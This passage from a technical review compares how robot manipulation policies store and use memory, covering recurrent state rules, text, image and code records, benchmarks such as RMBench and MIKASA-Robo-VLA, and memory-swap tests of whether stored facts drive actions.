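h(t) = a(t) h(t − 1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

Here k(t) is a cue that determines where in the memory the new content v(t) goes, and a(t) controls how fast older content fades. Suppose each scoop adds 1 to the same memory entry, which keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. A scoop takes about 125 steps, so the entry is 1 after the first scoop and about 1.88 after the second. The action generator can use that difference to determine when to stop.

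Another version, Gated DeltaNet-2, first erases the content stored under the same cue:

h(t) = α(t) [I − β(t) k(t) k(t)ᵀ] h(t − 1) + β(t) v(t) k(t)ᵀ

If α and β are 1 and the two scoops produce the same cue and content, the second scoop leaves the memory unchanged. This rule suits facts that replace older ones, such as an object's current location, but seems less suited to counting.

Vanjani and colleagues compared these rules on a real arm. A third version, Mamba-3, adds content like Mamba-2 but also rotates the stored values over time. Besides the soil task and the timed wait with the pot and the pepper, the arm had to put a sponge on a plate and return it to its original position. Each figure is a percentage of 20 trials:

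| Controller | Exactly two scoops | Soil task completed | Timed wait task | Sponge returned | Average of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA with eight past images | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Gated Memory Policy | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 6.7 |
| ReCAT with Mamba-2 | 100 | 85 | 95 | 20 | 66.7 |
| ReCAT with Mamba-3 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 63.3 |
| ReCAT with Gated DeltaNet-2 | 70 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 50.0 |

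The two versions that add did better at the soil task, as expected from the equations. But Gated DeltaNet-2 made exactly two scoops in 14 of 20 trials and completed the task in only four of those, so most of its failures came after it had counted correctly. The researchers did not measure the count inside the network, and they present the explanation as a hypothesis.

ReCAT scored 66.7%, while the best of five other controllers that the researchers trained on the same demonstrations scored 8.3%. That controller was the version of X-VLA whose five-second window was too short for a single scoop. Larger models with memory did not fit on the robot's graphics processor, so the researchers left them out. Gated Memory Policy, which did well on its own designers' tasks, stopped after one scoop in 13 of 20 trials.

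An average score hides how differently the two models did on the sponge task. ReCAT with Mamba-2 remembered better than X-VLA but was worse at the first part, getting the sponge onto the plate. It managed this in only four trials, then returned the sponge to the right place in all four. X-VLA got the sponge onto the plate in 15 trials but returned it to the right place in two.

ReCAT's success also depended on the size of its memory. It completed the soil task in 15% of trials with a state width of 32, 20% with 64, 85% with 128 and 0% with 256. A larger memory can store at least as much as a smaller one, so the failure at 256 must have come from training. The researchers used the width of 128 for their main results. They trained each version only once, so another training run might give quite different figures.

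### Using predictions to decide what to store

The training in ReCAT and Chronos rewards the right action but does not directly indicate which past details the memory should keep. *PREM* (Huang, Zhang and Xie, 2026) also trains its network to predict what the camera will show at the next planning step, which makes the memory more likely to keep information about how the scene is changing.

PREM also uses the prediction error while the robot is working. Its memory has one vector for each patch of the image. At every update, the network proposes a new vector for each patch, and the program moves the stored one part of the way towards it:

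M(t) = M(t − 1) + β [ M̃(t) − M(t − 1) ]

M̃(t) is the proposal, and β depends on how badly the network predicted that patch compared with the rest of the image. β is about 0.26 for a patch with a typical error and close to 1 for a patch with a much larger error. A block that moves unexpectedly therefore changes the memory more than the table around it does.

Huang and colleagues added this memory to π0.5 and raised its average success rate on five RMBench tasks from 14.4% to 83.8%. They tested the parts of the memory separately only on another set of tasks, in which the robot has to catch or follow moving objects. There, π0.5 alone succeeded in 9.6% of trials. Adding a recurrent memory raised this to 15.4%, training the memory to predict raised it to 18.3%, and using the prediction errors to control the memory's updates raised it to 20.7%. The prediction signals helped with moving objects,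 but the large gain on RMBench might have come mostly from the recurrent memory itself.

Four of the methods have published results on RMBench, but their averages cover different tasks. Three tasks appear in all four sets of results:

| Task | ReCAT | Chronos | MemoAct | PREM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange blocks before and after pressing a button | 96% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Return a block to its original pad | 100% | 98% | 41% | 100% |
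| Exchange two T-shaped objects | 64% | 93% | 53% | 99% |
| Published average | 62.4% over nine tasks | 73.6% over seven | 49.1% over four | 83.8% over five |

On the seven tasks that Chronos attempted, ReCAT would average 65.6%. The methods also differ in their cameras and in how much training they had beforehand, so the table can't be used to rank their memories. All the methods had trouble with some tasks. In one, the robot reads two digits and presses each of two buttons the number of times given by its digit. ReCAT succeeded in 6% of trials and Chronos in 2%.

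### Letting a large model choose during training

Workspace Models, a method from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, guides the memory more directly. The paper appeared in September 2026, and MIT announced the work on 1 December in an article by Shipps (2026), *A new form of memory helps robots learn complex skills*.

Other recent systems have a large vision-language model search through past camera frames while the robot is working, which is slow. Workspace Models moves this work to training. One large model reviews the training videos, and another extracts information about where things are. Together they pick out the details that matter for the task. A smaller network, the Workspace Model, then learns to compress everything the robot has seen into a few vectors that contain those details. A second small network learns to choose actions from the vectors.

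After training, the robot uses only the two small networks and can plan its next move in milliseconds. To put a block back in a drawer, for example, it does not have to query a large model about where the block came from. However, the quality of the training signal depends on the large models' choices. If they miss a detail, the small network is less likely to learn to keep it.

A Russian news report, Губайловский's *Большая ИИ-модель обучает «мышечную память» роботов, чтобы они стали быстрее и точнее*, gives an accuracy of up to 92% in tests with a robot arm. That figure comes from different tasks, so it does not show whether Workspace Models remember better than ReCAT or Chronos.

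## Robot arms that record their progress in words, images or code

If an arm running ReCAT or Chronos makes one scoop too many, an engineer can't look up how many scoops it had counted, because its memory is a list of unlabelled numbers. Other recent systems keep the record outside the network that moves the arm, in a form that people can read. Their common structure is:

m(t) = update( m(t − 1), o(t) )

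c(t) = select( m(t), o(t) )

a(t) = π( o(t), c(t) )

Here o(t) is the observation, m(t) is the record, c(t) is the command or skill that the selector picks, and a(t) is the action. The motor policy π has no memory, so the arm relies on the record m(t) to tell apart moments that give the same observation.

### A text memory that changes after each event

*HeLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the record as a few short lines of text. It combines a high-level vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, with a low-level VLA, π0, which receives the current image and a command such as "press the blue button". After every ten steps of movement, the program calls the high-level model in one of two modes.

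In detect mode, the model receives the current image, the memory and the current command. It picks one event from a fixed list, such as "blue button pressed", or outputs "none". It is instructed to report an event only if the image clearly shows that the step is complete. If it outputs "none", the memory and the command stay the same.

If the model reports an event, the program calls the model again in update mode to write the new memory and choose the next command. A new instruction from the user also triggers an update. The update depends on the instruction, the old memory and the event, so it works like the memory rule of a finite-state controller whose memory states are lines of text.

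The text has two fields. Working memory tracks progress on the current instruction, and episodic memory keeps a summary for later instructions. One task uses both: the arm watches a person press three coloured buttons, then has to press them in the same order. If the person presses blue, green and red, the text changes like this:

| What has just happened | Command | Working memory | Episodic memory |
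|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction: watch the person | wait | Progress: none (Goal: observe) | None |
| Person presses blue | wait | Progress: blue (Goal: observe) | None |
| Person presses green | wait | Progress: blue, green (Goal: observe) | None |
| Person presses red | done | task done (None) | Previous_Progress: blue, green, red |
| Second instruction: repeat the order | press the blue button | Progress: none (Goal: blue, green, red) | unchanged |
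| Arm presses blue | press the green button | Progress: blue (Goal: blue, green, red) | unchanged |
| Arm presses green | press the red button | Progress: blue, green (Goal: blue, green, red) | unchanged |
| Arm presses red | done | task done (None) | unchanged |

Kim and colleagues trained the high-level model on images from short recordings of single steps, paired with the text that would be in memory at each stage, so they did not need recordings of whole sequences. The same image of a finished press can go with "Count: 0 (Goal: 3)" or "Count: 2 (Goal: 3)". Someone still had to define the events, commands and memory changes for each task and mark the frames that show each event.

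Researchers tested HeLM on a real robot arm. Five tasks involved a single instruction: pressing a button up to three times, pressing three buttons in order, wiping a window in sections, searching drawers for a toy, and moving a banana twice with a button press in between.

| Controller | Steps completed | Whole task correct, including stopping |
|---|---|---|
| HeLM | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| Same high-level model, storing images instead of text | 72.9% | 29.3% |
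| π0 with a learned memory bank | 39.5% | 0% |
| π0 alone | 16.7% | 0% |

The two zeros are weak evidence about memory because π0 has no output for "stop". The image version is a fairer comparison because it can stop and learned from the same event labels. In the button-counting task, it made most of the presses but never stopped correctly. On five other tasks that required information from an earlier instruction, HeLM completed 89.2% of the steps and the image version completed 16.6%.

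A simulated experiment tested a high-level model with and without its text memory on the ten tasks of Chung and colleagues, some of which require a fixed number of repetitions. The memoryless VLA π0.5 succeeded in 36.5% of trials by itself. Adding the high-level model without the text memory lowered this to 12.0%, because the model kept losing track of completed steps. The full system, with both, reached 58.5%. On the six tasks that depended most on memory, the figures were 10.0%, 0% and 45.8%, in the same order.

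### Storing selected images

*MemER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) records progress as camera images. About once a second, its high-level model receives the last eight frames, which cover four seconds, and up to eight older images from memory. It then chooses the next command for the low-level policy, a version of π0.5, and marks recent frames as candidates for memory.

Successive calls to the model include overlapping frames, so the model often nominates the same moment several times. If the program stored every nomination, one scoop could look like three scoops. The program groups nominations that are no more than five frames apart and keeps the middle one of each group. For example, if the model nominates frames 1, 3, 3, 4 and 10, the first four form one group and frame 10 forms another, so the program keeps frames 3 and 10.

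The model learned which frames to nominate from 50 demonstrations per task and a simple rule for each kind of step. For scooping, the rule was to keep the last frame of each scoop going into a bowl and no frames of the scoop returning to its place, so the stored images work as a tally of scoops. When the arm had to put exact numbers of scoops of peanuts and jelly beans into two bowls, it was off by one scoop in total over 20 trials.

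In this experiment, replacing the stored images with text raised the error from one scoop to ten, and using both raised it to 13. In another task, the arm had to find 60 objects in three bins, over 20 trials, without searching any bin unnecessarily. It did so for 57 objects with images, 28 with text and 49 with both.

The two texts recorded different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict HeLM's. MemER's text listed the commands the model had given, whether or not the arm had carried them out. After a failed grasp, the model tended to continue with the usual order of steps. A command to look in the left bin also didn't record what was in the bin. HeLM's text changed only when the model detected a finished event, and it stated the count directly. The image memories also differed, since Kim and colleagues' version had neither MemER's clip of recent frames nor its grouping.

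A survey, *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), reports a smaller difference. Across four models and three manipulation tools, robots completed the full sequence in an average of 40.4% of trials with a structured record and 35.5% with images alone. The two methods did about equally well when a later instruction concerned something the robot had seen in passing.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECoMEM*, replaced free text with records of fixed types, such as "object 2 is inside container 1". Hand-checked code updates the records from the camera images and the arm's own position and gripper readings. The code records each event once, when the evidence first confirms it, and a count is the number of distinct events recorded. A small trained network converts the records into input for π0.5.

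A real robot arm had to scoop and pour beans a set number of times. Its count went up only if the lifted scooper held beans, so after an empty scoop the arm tried again. Across this task and another, in which it moved a cup back and forth, the arm succeeded in 68 of 79 trials, compared with 5 of 58 for π0.5 without memory.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with published scores on 16 simulated memory tasks. Their method averaged 82.4%, while MemER averaged 42.4%. MemER did better on only one task, which depended on a brief visual signal that a stored image can preserve directly.

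### A program that steers a memoryless policy

HeLM and MemER give the motor policy commands in words. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program that acts on the movement itself. The motor policy, π0.5, learns the necessary skills from demonstrations and then stays unchanged. The program stores the plan, the current stage, the target object and any counts. Its rules set a goal for each stage, check whether the stage is complete and update the stored state.

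In one of their tasks, a card names the colour of the block that the arm should pick up, and someone then removes the card. The image now shows two blocks and no reason to prefer either, but the program has stored the colour. It locates the right block and scores each draft movement by how close the gripper would end up. In one dimension, with x as the end of the movement and g as the position of the block, the score is

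R = −(x − g)²

If v is the adjustment that π0.5 makes to the draft at one step of generating a movement, the program changes this to

v + λ dR/dx = v + 2λ(g − x)

Suppose the draft ends at 2, the blue block is at 10 and the red one is at −10. The program adds 16λ if the card indicated blue and −24λ if it indicated red. The same network can produce either movement from the same image. The strength λ falls as the gripper approaches the block, so that the learned policy controls the grasp.

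The program decides whether a stage is complete by regularly checking the joint readings and asking a vision-language model about the latest images. A check is positive if either source indicates completion, and the program moves to the next stage when three of the last five checks are positive. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least three false alarms in five checks would be about 0.1%. Real errors are less independent, because the arm may block the view during several checks in a row.

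A coding agent, a language model that writes and edits software, improves the program from rollouts, which are complete attempts at the task:

1. The robot attempts the task while the program logs its stored state, its goals and the stages it considers complete.
2. The benchmark, which can check the true outcome, reports which stages succeeded.
3. The agent compares the two to find the stage that failed. It then works out whether the goal was wrong or the completion check was too strict or too lenient.
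4. The agent edits the code, and the robot tries again.

Zhao and colleagues froze the agent's best-performing version for the final tests. On six tasks, its completion rate was 18.4 percentage points higher than the first version's. The edits require no new demonstrations, but they do require reliable verdicts on each stage.

This division of work also reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Suppose a robot has to press each of three buttons once, twice or three times. That makes 27 combinations of targets, each with many intermediate stages. A network that learns from demonstrations what to remember needs examples of how earlier presses change the next action, and it may fail on combinations it has not seen. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the demonstrations only have to show how to press each button, because the program does the counting.

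HeLM has a similar advantage. Its high-level model had trained on at most three presses, but HeLM completed seven in every trial. Both methods work only if the past can be recorded in a few symbols. Kim and colleagues did not test quantities that change continuously, such as the level of a liquid.

In 160 simulated trials over 12 tasks, the program raised the success rate of π0.5 from 41.3% to 60.1%. PrediMem, which has a high-level model and stored images, reached 45.6%. On a small real arm, the program raised successes from 9 to 20 out of 35.

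These gains may not carry over to other tasks. Zhao and colleagues kept only simulated tasks that π0.5 had the movement skills to do but failed because it lacked history. The program also guides the gripper towards the target, which might help even when the task needs no memory. They did not test the guidance without the memory, so the results do not separate the two effects.

### A humanoid that calls skills from a library

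In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a general vision-language model, GPT Astra, controls a Unitree G1 humanoid without a VLA. The model chooses from a library of skills: walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it. After each skill returns its result, the model chooses the next one.

The robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen and saves images, laser scans and its own positions. Astra uses this data to build a three-dimensional simulation of the room. The simulation and the saved images serve as a lasting spatial memory that is available even when objects are out of view.

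In one demonstration, a person asks for some medicine and tells the robot to throw out a spoiled carton. The medicine is out of sight, but the saved images show the model which drawer to open. The robot takes out the medicine, hands it over and then discards the carton. In another demonstration, the robot gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away spoiled milk and juice. The view changes with every trip, so the model also needs a record of which steps have succeeded. The videos show that this approach can work, but they don't show how often it does.

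*EmbodiedBrain* (2026) describes a similar test with the same models of robot and controller. The robot approached a bed, went to a fruit and vegetable area and returned to the same bed, using its memory of the first visit. The researchers switched off some of the lights between the two visits to the bed.

### Missed events, delays and lasting errors

A readable record makes failures easier to diagnose. When their arm closed its gripper beside a block, Zhao and colleagues could see that the program had stored the right target and that the error was in the movement. Text also takes up less space than images. After eight events, HeLM used under 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 28 for the version that stored images. MemER stores images and has no way to delete them, which could become a problem in tasks that last for hours.

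The main weakness is the step that writes the record. In HeLM's button-counting task, mistakes have different consequences:

| What happened | What the model detected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The press failed | nothing | the count is right and the arm tries again |
| The press worked | nothing | the arm presses once too often |
| The press failed | a press | the arm stops one press short |

False detections were HeLM's most common failure. In the drawer task, the model sometimes reported that the arm had opened a drawer when it had not, and detection errors affected a third of the trials. The system could not correct its memory afterwards. It can also miss an event that begins and ends within the ten steps between checks.

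More frequent checks would help, but large models are slow. A full cycle of HeLM took 1.9 seconds on average. With much smaller models, HeLM took only 0.7 seconds per cycle but completed 58.7% of the steps instead of 85.7%. When Sridhar and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the high-level model, each answer took 10 to 15 seconds and the robot failed completely. HomeBody's large model makes fewer decisions because each skill handles its own movements and retries. HomeBody is still slow, though. Its demonstration videos are heavily sped up, according to 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026).

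A good motor policy may not be able to make up for an error in the record. Liu and colleagues showed this by replacing the descriptions of particular objects with general ones such as "an object" when their program wrote its records. In a task with hidden objects, the share of correct target locations fell from 98% to 20% and the success rate from 86% to 24%, even though the policy still received the full instruction. Adding correct but irrelevant records also lowered success on the same task, from 84% to 42%.

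A robot's success can depend as much on the model that writes its records as on the model that reads them. *Towards Agentic Robots* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in 47.2% of trials when it used its own records and in 69.5% when it used records written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5.

An entry can also become false after the robot writes it, for example when someone moves an object. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, recommends that robots distinguish what they observed from what they inferred. It also warns that a robot should not delete an object's last known location just because it fails to see the object, since something may be blocking the view.

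*REMM* (Senthilkumaran, Wickramarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot memory in which new observations can cancel earlier conclusions. The memory keeps all the evidence permanently and links each conclusion to the facts that support it. If a robot has recorded a table as cleared and someone puts a cup back on it, the new observation cancels "cleared" and the robot schedules a corrective action. In tests where people disturbed the scene, robots using this memory completed an average of 91% of the task, compared with 57% for the best alternative. An operator helped in some of the study's 51 trials.

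This method depends on new evidence reaching the robot. *SPARK* (2026) describes a robot that looks for such evidence itself. One part of the system searches the memory for doubtful entries about places, and another plans a return visit to those places. The robot then removes or replaces the entries that its new observations contradict.

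## Testing whether a robot's memory decides what it does

A robot can keep a correct record of the past and still act without using it. This may not be clear from its success rate, because a robot can succeed at a task meant to test memory without using the record. It may guess right, as the robot in the triple T-maze could have done on many of its trips. It may leave its arm in a position that shows what it has just done, and act on that position instead. The scene may also contain a cue that the designers missed. Failures are just as hard to interpret, since a robot that remembers the right drawer can still miss the handle.

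### Tasks that hide the cue

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing controllers, test whether a robot's memory decides what it does by controlling what the robot can see. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues), released in October 2026, contains 90 simulated tasks. In 80 of them, the cue that determines the right action disappears from view. The other ten are controls in which the cue stays visible, so a robot that fails them has some problem other than a forgotten cue.

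In the RememberColor task, the robot sees a coloured cube, which then disappears. Later it has to pick out the cube of the same colour from a group. Some versions add more cubes, and others lengthen the wait.

For 70 of the tasks, Cherepanov and colleagues could work out how long the cue is absent before the robot has to use it. In 28 of these, the gap is longer than 16 camera frames (1.6 seconds), the longest fixed window of past images among the models they reviewed. A model that sees only such a window loses the cue before it has to choose. Some tasks also freeze the arm while the cue is visible or during the wait, which makes it harder for the robot to store the answer in its pose. The researchers acknowledge that they have not ruled out every shortcut.

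One model, π0.5 without memory, succeeded in an average of 21.1% of trials across 14 of the tasks. Random movements succeeded only once in 4,500 trials, but a skilful robot that guesses is a better comparison, because it can succeed without memory. On the seven tasks that offer a choice among equally likely candidates, π0.5 succeeded in 33 of 140 trials. A robot that guessed and always carried out its choice would average 35. In RememberColor with five cubes, π0.5 succeeded in 25% of trials, or 30% with the longer wait, compared with 20% for guessing.

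Two of the 14 tasks were controls in which the robot had to intercept a moving ball. π0.5 succeeded in 40% of trials on one and 5% on the other, so a hidden cue cannot explain all of its failures. These controls may still require a little memory, because a single image does not show how fast the ball is moving.

### Returning a block to its original pad

*RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies tasks by the smallest number of past observations a perfect policy would have to keep. Five of its nine tasks for a simulated two-armed robot require one, and the other four require at least two. The count assumes that the robot receives only the overall instruction. If someone also told it which step it was on, almost any long task would seem to need no memory.

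In the Put Back Block task, a block starts on one of four pads. The robot moves it to the centre, presses a button, and then has to return it to its original pad. By then all the pads are empty, so the robot needs one image from before it first moved the block.

The researchers trained eight policies on 50 demonstrations per task and ran each policy 100 times on every task:

| Policy | Kind of memory | Put Back Block | Average of nine tasks |
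|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | none | 0% | 5.8% |
| ACT | none | 0% | 5.9% |
| QwenOFT | none | 0% | 5.7% |
| X-VLA | none | 18% | 9.8% |
| π0.5 | none | 11% | 10.4% |
| MemER | selected images | 0% | 8.7% |
| MemoryVLA | bank of stored observations | 50% | 19.4% |
| Mem-0 | first image, recent images and finished steps | 90% | 42.0% |

Chen and colleagues' own design, Mem-0, keeps the first image of the current step until that step ends. In Put Back Block, Mem-0 treats the whole task as one step, so this image shows the block on its original pad. When the researchers removed the stored image, success fell from 90% to 35%.

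Some of the low scores have little to do with memory. Every policy scored zero on a task that required pressing two buttons a given number of times. Mem-0 has to detect the end of each step from its camera images, and pressing a button barely changes them. When the simulator signaled the end of each step instead, Mem-0's average on the four harder tasks rose from 28.5% to 45.3%, with no change to its memory. On a real robot, it averaged 22.5% on three tasks, mostly because it handled the blocks imprecisely.

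Scores on RMBench have risen quickly. By September 2026, *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had reported an average of 94.0%. Its model feeds recent footage, with time stamps, into a network already trained to interpret video, and has no separate memory module. The model also scored 74.0% on five tasks from the older MIKASA-Robo suite.

### Objects that look alike

Chung and colleagues' bowl-lifting task belongs to LIBERO-Mem, a set of ten simulated tasks in which the robot has to keep track of particular objects. In another task, the robot puts a bowl into the nearest basket and then has to move the empty basket to the middle. The basket hides the bowl, so the robot has to remember which basket it used. In a companion task, the robot has to move the basket that contains the bowl.

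The arm finishes the first step above the basket it has just used, so a memoryless policy that starts the second step from there could use the arm's position to choose the correct action.

Chung and colleagues measured the share of subgoals that each model completed. Lifting a bowl and putting it back three times, for example, counts as six subgoals. π0, which processes one image at a time, averaged 5.0% over the ten tasks. SlotVLA, which represents the scene as a small set of objects, averaged 0% with one image and 5.0% with eight. The researchers' own model, which adds a recurrent memory for each object, reached only 14.8% even though it was also given the correct current subgoal, so it must have problems besides memory. HeLM later succeeded in 58.5% of trials on the same ten tasks.

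### Two controllers in the same starting scene

In some newer benchmarks, the robot has to find the cue before it can remember it. *MomentMem* (2026) introduces VMBench, nine tasks that depend on briefly seen visual details that are hard to put into words. In some tasks, the robot first has to open a drawer or scan with a detector. *ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces 35 tasks in which a simulated robot turns its head and torso to search a wide, curved table.

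In one comparison, the memoryless π0.5 and MemER received the same instruction and started from the same scene. In one pair of runs, the robot had to arrange a large, a medium and a small block from left to right. Once the medium block was in place, MemER went on to look for the small one, but π0.5 returned to the medium block and kept moving it.

In another pair, the robot had to look at a coloured patch on the back of a grey block and then put the block on the pad of that colour. MemER used the colour it had seen to choose the pad. π0.5 kept going back to inspect the block and never placed it.

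These runs are illustrations, and the two controllers differ in more than memory, because MemER also has a high-level model. Li and colleagues made a closer comparison by training one design with and without memory:

| What the model stores | Familiar kinds of scene | New backgrounds and denser clutter |
|---|---|---|
| No past images | 27.4% | 6.1% |
| Up to 12 images, one after each planned sequence of movements | 63.0% | 47.6% |
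| Up to 12 images, one whenever the predicted step changes | 28.1% | 16.0% |

Storing images at regular intervals helped a great deal, but storing them only when the model predicted a new step hardly helped in familiar scenes. The model often predicted new steps at the wrong time and so missed useful views.

Li and colleagues also examined what the robot had seen in the runs that failed. In familiar scenes, the robot running π0.5 never saw all the relevant objects in 21% of its failures. In another 41%, it had seen them all, but they were not all in its final view. In the remaining 38%, they were all in view at the end. For MemER, the figures were 9%, 14% and 77%. Most of MemER's failures ended with all the relevant objects in view, so forgetting where an object was is unlikely to have caused them.

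### Why removing the memory is weak evidence

Better results with memory do not prove that the robot used the stored facts. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, point out that removing a memory also changes the computation inside the network. A network that has always received input from its memory may perform worse without that input, even if the missing content was irrelevant. An unchanged success rate is also hard to interpret, because memory may help in some trials and hurt in as many others.

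Tests on the Shell Game show that a high success rate doesn't prove that a robot uses its memory. In this task from MIKASA-Robo, the robot has to touch the cup that hides a ball. *MemoryVLA* (2025) reports a gain of 41 percentage points over the previous best model on the touching version of the task. Luo and colleagues tested a publicly shared model of the same design, though not the original. When they blocked it from reading its memory, its success rate fell only from 94.0% to 93.5%.

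One reason is that a trial counts as a success if the robot touches the right cup at any point, even after touching a wrong one. In another set of runs, the robot visited the right cup first in 88 of 177 successful trials with memory and 88 of 178 without, so about half of the successes came after a wrong first choice. The two findings are compatible because a model can outperform other models for reasons besides its memory.

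### Replacing one fact with another

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues proposed the Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol, which changes what a memory contains as well as removing it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the robot with its normal memory, then repeat the run exactly. Any difference shows how much the results vary without an intervention.
2. Block the memory, and in another run supply the correct fact or decision. This shows how much the memory helps and how well the robot can do when it knows the answer.
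3. Change the stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer can represent. This tests whether the robot reacts to meaningless changes.
4. Replace a stored record with another that contains the same relevant fact, such as a different record of a red cube.
5. Replace it with one that contains a different fact, such as a record of a blue cube.
6. Compare how often each change alters the result, and score the robot's choice separately from its movements where possible.

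If the fact stored in the robot's memory determines its action, replacing that fact with a different one should change the robot's choice. Changing the memory slightly, or replacing it with another memory that stores the same fact, should rarely change the choice.

Suppose that, in n pairs of runs, a change to the memory turns b successes into failures and c failures into successes. The protocol uses two measures:

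D = (b − c)/n

ρ = (b + c)/n

D is the net benefit of the original memory, and ρ is the share of results that changed when the memory was replaced. If the robot does better with the original memory in 15 of 100 pairs and better with the replacement in another 15, D is zero but ρ is 30%. To test whether the fact in the memory matters, Luo and colleagues take ρ for replacements that state a different fact and subtract ρ for replacements that state the same fact.

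This test was run on RememberColor with a model that attempted each task twice and could use records from the first attempt in the second. Exact repeats changed none of the 388 results. The tiny numerical change altered 11.9% of them, replacements with the same fact altered 13.1%, and replacements with a different fact altered 14.2%. The memory affected what the robot did, but the difference of about one percentage point between the two kinds of replacement is too small to show that the colour mattered.

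However, the robot saw the coloured cube again at the start of the second attempt, so it did not need the old record. It also succeeded only slightly more often than a robot that guesses. The altered records did not always reach the part of the network that makes the choice. The exact repeats did not include the installation procedure required for the tiny change, and that procedure may have caused some of the 11.9%.

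Luo and colleagues therefore built ChainBench, a test that does require memory. An early episode shows which of two drawers contains an object. After other episodes in the same scene, the robot has to choose a drawer while both are closed, and it cannot try the other one if it is wrong. A program uses stored records to choose the drawer, and π0.5 carries out the movement.

| Information available | Right drawer chosen | Task completed |
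|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| Stored records | 100% | 74.3% |
| Correct answer supplied | 100% | 74.3% |

The program always chose correctly when it had the records, so the remaining failures were in movement. In a separate test of 401 cases, the tiny changes and same-fact replacements altered no decisions, while the different-fact replacements altered all 401, as expected if a stored fact determines the choice. But the program used a simple matching rule on carefully prepared records, so the result is not evidence that a learned robot memory would pass. Luo and colleagues also developed the protocol's criteria after finishing the experiments, so a new test is desirable.

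### Swapping the memories

A more direct test is to give the robot the memory of a different past. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) applied their version, the Counterfactual Memory Audit, to Mem-0 on Put Back Block. The block started on a different pad in each of two paired histories, but both ended with identical images, joint positions, instructions and internal clocks. The researchers then ran the same network with each memory in turn, using the same random numbers, and checked which pad the arm moved the block towards.

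Mem-0 had completed the task in all 20 preliminary trials. In the audit, swapping the memory changed its movement in all 64 pairs, but Mem-0 chose the right pad in only 72.9% of decisions. Each pair tested two memories with three sets of random numbers, giving six decisions. Mem-0 got all six right in 20 pairs. Guessing would get all six right in about one pair, so the memory guided many choices, though not reliably. Most of the errors involved one pad, which Mem-0 chose correctly only 11.5% of the time, compared with at least 86.5% for each of the others.

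The result was different when the robot had to swap two blocks. At one late decision, changing the memory altered the movement in all 24 pairs, but the arm headed for the same pad with either memory. If the researchers had measured only whether the movement changed, they would have mistaken this for correct use of memory.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped memories during ordinary runs of Put Back Block and let the robot continue. Mem-0 succeeded in 47 of 48 runs when its own history was restored, but when it was given a history in which the block had started on a different pad, it headed for that pad in all 48. A second model, BridgeVLA++, did the same. Yin and colleagues found a similar effect with video. When they hid one completed pick-and-place event, their model's count fell by one, and when they substituted footage from another run, the robot went to the target shown in that footage.

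The test is harder on real hardware. When Zhang and colleagues ran Put Back Block on a real two-armed robot, it chose the right tray in 6 of 32 runs, chose the wrong one in 6, and made no clear choice in 19. The robot did not always move in the same direction when they repeated a run with the same starting conditions. Changing the random numbers altered the planned joint positions about nine times as much as swapping the memory did.

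### How to run a memory-swap test

Someone who can save and replace a robot's memory could test it as follows, here with the soil task:

1. Find two histories that call for different actions at the same point. After one scoop the arm should scoop again, and after two it should lay down the shovel.
2. Make the observations match. Put the arm in the same pose and the pot in the same condition, and check every other input, including clocks and previous actions. Then train a classifier to identify the history from these inputs alone, as Chaix-Eichel and colleagues did on the figure eight. If it does better than guessing on new examples, the inputs still contain a cue.
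3. Take the robot through both histories and save its memory after each.
4. Start from the matched scene with the one-scoop memory, then again with the two-scoop memory. Use the same random numbers both times.
5. As controls, restore each memory to its own run, and try a memory from another run with the same number of scoops. Neither should change the choice.
6. Repeat this with many pairs and several sets of random numbers. Count the pairs in which both choices are right, and record separately whether the arm completes the movement.

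| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The one-scoop memory leads to another scoop and the two-scoop memory to stopping | The memory determines the choice |
| The arm makes the same choice with both memories | The memory does not determine the choice at this point |
| A different memory of the same number of scoops also changes the choice | The controller is reacting to something other than the count |
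| The arm makes the right choice but spills the soil | The problem is motor skill |

If the arm makes no clear choice at first, the run should continue for a while. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, every early movement was ambiguous, but the robot later headed for the pad stored in its memory in all 24 runs with each kind of history.

Swapping a text memory can be as simple as changing "Count: 1" to "Count: 2". If the robot uses its own position as a memory, the experimenter has to move the robot, as Carvalho and Nolfi did in their maze.
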